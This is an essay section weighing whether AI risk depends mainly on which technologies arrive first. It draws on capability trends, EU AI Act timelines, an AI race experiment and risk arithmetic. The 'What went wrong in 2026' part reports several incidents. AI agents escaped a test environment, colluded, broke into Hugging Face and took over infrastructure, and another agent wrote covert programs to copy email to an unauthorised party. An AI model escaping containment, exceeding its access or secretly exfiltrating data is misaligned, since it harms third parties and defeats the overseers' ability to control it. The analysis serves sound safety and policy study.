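His other example concerns disaster shelters, which would help civilisation recover after a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. Many altruists support them because they want humanity to settle space. Tomasik expects space settlement to increase suffering, so he thinks people who share his values should probably oppose them. Suppose ten people work for shelters, one works against them, and progress depends on the difference, which is 9. If education multiplies both groups by a hundred, the difference becomes 1,000 − 100 = 900. The opponents would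 do no worse in an election, because their share hasn't changed, but a hundred times as much effort now goes into something they think is harmful.

The two sides could do better by making a deal. 100 of the supporters are only cancelling out the work of the 100 opponents. If those 200 people instead worked together on something both sides want, such as preventing wars, the shelters would still have 900 people working on them. The opponents would be better off than without the deal, but they might still be worse off than before anyone was educated. With only 100 people, they have little to offer in exchange for a larger concession.

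Education might also change what people want. The opponents' share would have to rise from about 9 per cent to almost half for the difference to stay at 9 among 1,100 people. Tomasik thinks wisdom usually helps most groups and hopes that cases like the shelters are rare, but he advises people who want to reduce suffering to watch for other such cases.

Bargaining by itself also does nothing for those who can't take part. The Habermas Machine uses participants' written opinions to predict how they would rank a statement. Farm animals, future generations and any conscious software can't supply such opinions, so what they get from a deal depends on whether the people making it care about them.

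## Does AI risk depend mainly on which technologies are speeded up?

Anyone who wants to slow AI down or speed up the growth of social wisdom assumes that AI is advancing faster than the institutions that have to deal with it. The evidence for this is usually a comparison between rapid AI progress and the slow pace of legislation.

### The pace of AI and the pace of law

The curve comes mostly from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI can do unaided. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. In its table of January 2026, that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for this length. The UK's AI Security Institute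 found 4.2 months for tasks that models have an 80 per cent chance of completing, and forecasters at AI Futures gave 4 to 4.5 months.

These readings overlap, since at least some of them reuse METR's data. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated recent results by up to 20 per cent. It also warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a length the strongest models had reached by May. A model that completes a well-defined programming task half the time is still far from doing a programmer's job.

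The European Union's AI Act has followed a slower timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act comes into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

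The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law postponed them in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses were delayed by sixteen months. If the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will double four times during that delay, and AI will handle tasks sixteen times as long when the duties begin as it did on the original date.

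The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch, with the best systems improving significantly from month to month while major laws usually take years. Policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, harm may occur before they act.

### Does a faster pace mean a wider gap?

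In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the gap between AI and its overseers as AI's capabilities minus society's capacity to control them. They point out that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and nor does wisdom. Without such scales, we can't conclude that the gap grows every month. For example, an increase from one hour to sixteen is fifteen extra hours on an ordinary scale, but four equal steps on a scale that counts doublings. Nobody knows which of these scales, if either, tracks the danger.

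Even if capability and control were measured on a common scale, faster growth in capability wouldn't prove that control was inadequate. Suppose capability rises from 100 to 200 while control rises from 300 to 350. Control has grown more slowly but still exceeds capability by 150. If control instead starts at 90 and both rise by 100, control is inadequate throughout because it stays 10 below capability, even though both grow by the same amount.

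A lot depends on how a law is written. A duty to test a model before release applies to next year's model as well as this year's. A fixed number ages faster. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but developers can now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which Bengio and colleagues say may weaken thresholds of this kind. (The Commission can change the number without a new Act.)

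A law can also be in force and still miss what it was meant to catch, and more time would not by itself fix bad drafting. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in the Act's duty to report serious incidents. It urges regulators to interpret the duty in light of its purpose, so that dangerous events don't go unreported.

Bengio and colleagues list ten obstacles to managing AI's risks, and only one is that AI moves faster than government. Others are that researchers can't reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, developers keep important information to themselves, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Slower progress would give researchers more time to work on explaining models' answers, but it would do little about secrecy or about who bears the harm.

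AI is clearly moving faster than legislation, but it is much harder to show that society is losing a little more control each month.

### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focus more on what happens once AI can do the work of human researchers than on today's gap. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast. Part of that growth comes from training, where computing power grows four- to fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Improvements made after the main training may add another factor of three. Together these have the same effect as making training runs more than thirty times larger every year.

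An invented example shows why the change might feel sudden. Suppose AI does 1 per cent as much research as people do, and the amount it does grows tenfold each year while the amount people do stays constant. After one year, the world's total research effort has risen by only 9 per cent. After two years it has roughly doubled, and after three it is eleven times what people do alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological development in less than ten. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. At the same rate, the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test would shrink to less than five months.

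They expect mathematics and computer science, which need little besides thought and computing, to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. Recent events fit this. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions in mathematics.

They claim only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with such rapid progress, not that the progress would be worse than the ordinary kind. Their argument depends most on the assumption that AI can substitute for researchers, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to Anthropic's own figures, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, but writing code is only part of research. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August 2026 essay whose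 title says that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. It is based on two case studies, in which agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions but the original researchers rejected both results.

### The reply from slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics of the idea that society will have no time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were also transformative. They argue that a new method affects the world only after somebody has turned it into products and organisations have changed how they work, and that there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen.

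Individuals have taken up AI quickly, and businesses more slowly. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week, although in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than 10 per cent of the population used AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half of them would be using it in a little under five years, though adoption often speeds up partway through. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

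In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) stands by the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI beginning to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work suddenly. His dispute with MacAskill and Moorhouse is therefore narrower than it looks, because they describe what would follow the discontinuity, while he describes the world before it.

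Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs but a much weaker reason to expect safety, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a procurement committee. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that defenders can use the same tools and that societies can become more resilient. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they became a standard part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a period in the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

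Slow adoption can even make misuse more dangerous, because it holds back defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which are among the slowest organisations to change. Resilience also requires many public bodies to act together, and they think the American government has become bad at this after decades of adding procedures and ways to block decisions. They still prefer trying to build resilience over restricting what AI companies may release, because they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones.

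Even if AI progressed more slowly, institutions would still have difficulty predicting its effects on society. A government can have years of warning that a technology is coming and still prepare for the wrong problem. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI's abilities have been easier to predict than its social effects. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay about how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say those about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

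### Competition as a cause

Tomasik doubts that the general pace of technology matters most. A section of his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk is headed "Wars and arms races may dominate". The forum commenter he quotes there on a new cold war reasons that basic research is a tiny part of the world economy, so almost any other influence on that research can outweigh the effect of growth. A second commenter would much rather have high growth and total peace than the reverse, and thinks companies are more likely than a nation at war to be satisfied with "tool AI", which has no aims of its own.

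That was too optimistic about companies. They now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and much of the current race is between firms in the same country, in peacetime. The Mint columnist suggests that each leading laboratory believes the first self-improving model will put its owner permanently ahead, and that none of their leaders trusts the others with that power. He thinks this belief is probably wrong, because rivals have so far caught up within months. If he is right, the companies are taking risks for a permanent lead that may not be possible, and persuading them of this would reduce the danger without changing the order in which technologies arrive.

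Direct evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. Each round, players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they tied. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen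 unsafe development.

The rules imply the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the unsafe option gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 per cent, a player does best by matching the rival's choice. In the last column, two players who both choose the unsafe option each get about a ninth of the payoff they would get if both chose the safe one, but neither gains by switching alone.

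Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that people who like taking risks would choose the unsafe option more often. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players followed their rivals. When two players were level and one had just chosen the safe option, that player's odds of switching to the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

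The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just taken a risk, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice rose slightly with a lead. The word "drives" in the title is also too strong for the data, since Fernández Domingos and Han themselves say they measured associations, not causes.

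The experiment can't show how much danger competition adds, because every participant had a rival. Someone developing the technology alone might also have taken the unsafe option, which paid more in each round. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI company that neglects safety can harm millions of strangers, so it may have even less reason to be careful.

Still, the table and the results support the same conclusion. When each side copies the other, one careless competitor can make everyone careless, and a credible promise of restraint can make others more careful. Better safety technology doesn't remove this problem if using it takes time.

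### What went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026), outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to work separately but had been communicating. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) reports that some of their assigned tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended.

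Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and says OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. There were earlier signs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports that researchers traced some back two months, and that OpenAI accepts it should have responded faster to some of them.

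A weaker model would probably have failed to get out, so the agents' abilities were necessary for the escape. But if the same models had arrived a year later, they would have escaped a year later, unless OpenAI had repaired the environment in the meantime. Preventing the escape didn't require a new protective technology, since engineers have known for decades how to cut a computer off from a network. Monitoring a thousand agents at once is a newer problem, and better tools for it might have shortened the delay in noticing. The strongest case is for better practice, because OpenAI had the warnings and didn't act on them in time.

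Anthropic's incidents are even clearer evidence that practice matters. As Anadolu Agency reported in July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, because the tests were set up incorrectly. Correct settings, or a routine check that the tests were closed as intended, would probably have prevented the breaches, whereas delaying the models would have postponed them without correcting the settings.

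Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI disclosed a third, different kind of event on 18 November. An agent had written programs for secretly copying outgoing email to someone with no right to see it, but it never ran them and no email was sent. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden instructions in the text they read. If so, there was no faulty setting to correct, and one of the safeguards may itself have caused the trouble. People would have needed to understand how such training changes a model before they relied on it. For that reason, this incident is the best argument of the group for putting understanding ahead of capability, although it was also the mildest.

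Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the word "rogue". They fear that investigators who focus on how the models behaved, rather than how managers designed and ran the tests, will make the company's defence for it. The investigators include a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Their findings could also show whether competition was partly to blame. A company in a hurry may well skip checks, but so may a careless one, and only evidence about deadlines, staffing and decisions could show which was the cause.

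We should be wary of concluding from these cases that AI risk is mostly a matter of good management, because we know only about the incidents that companies disclosed or outsiders discovered. The Institute for Law & AI mentions two others, from May and June 2026, that came to light only later. We also have the least evidence about the most alarming event, in which, CBS News reports, OpenAI's agents also took over some of the company's own infrastructure. The records that the outside investigators saw don't cover the period when this happened.

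More importantly, people survived these mistakes and could learn from them. OpenAI contained its agents and later paused some of its work. A scientific panel appointed by the United Nations defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. If a future system could resist being stopped, people might not get another chance after a misconfigured test. Good practice would matter just as much, but nobody could learn it by trial and error, so the safeguards would have to come first.

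### Why "mainly" may have no answer

Suppose that the chance of a dangerous capability arriving before its safeguards is 0.5, and that if it does, the chance that people mishandle it disastrously is 0.2. The risk is then

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Halving either number lowers the risk to 0.05, and reducing either to zero removes it. In that sense, the order of inventions and the handling are each responsible for all of the risk. Because the two numbers are multiplied, the risk cannot be divided into shares that show which one it mainly depends on.

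Competition makes the risk even harder to divide among its causes, because it affects both numbers. Suppose they would be 0.4 and 0.125 without a race. The risk would then be 0.05, so ending the race would also halve it. A historian could truthfully attribute half of the risk to the race, all of it to the order of events, or all of it to carelessness.

The formula also leaves out disasters that happen even though the safeguards came first. If the chance of mishandling is still 0.04 in that case, the total risk is

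0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

Getting the order right every time would lower this to 0.04. With these numbers, changing the order of inventions could remove at most two thirds of the risk. Perfect handling would remove all of it, but that is true almost by definition if "handling" covers everything people might do wrong. For a related reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against combining all of AI's dangers in a single equation. An AI that someone uses to do harm may work exactly as its makers intended, whereas an AI that pursues the wrong goal does not, and these two dangers need different safeguards.

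It is more useful to compare what the same effort would change. Using the simpler formula again, if a sum of money could pay for better test environments and trained inspectors, and these lowered the chance of mishandling from 0.2 to 0.16, the risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.08. The same sum might instead pay for a campaign that delays the dangerous capability by three months while work on the safeguards continues.

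The benefit of a three-month delay depends on how uncertain the two arrival dates are. Without the delay, either is equally likely to come first. Suppose the gap between them follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. A three-month delay then lowers the chance that the capability comes first from 50 per cent to about 45, and the risk falls only to 0.09, so the inspectors are the better choice. If the standard deviation is six months, the same delay lowers that chance to about 31 per cent and the risk to about 0.06, and the delay is clearly better. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI can achieve a delay of roughly a few months. That would help little if the safeguards could be many years away, but a great deal if researchers have nearly finished them.
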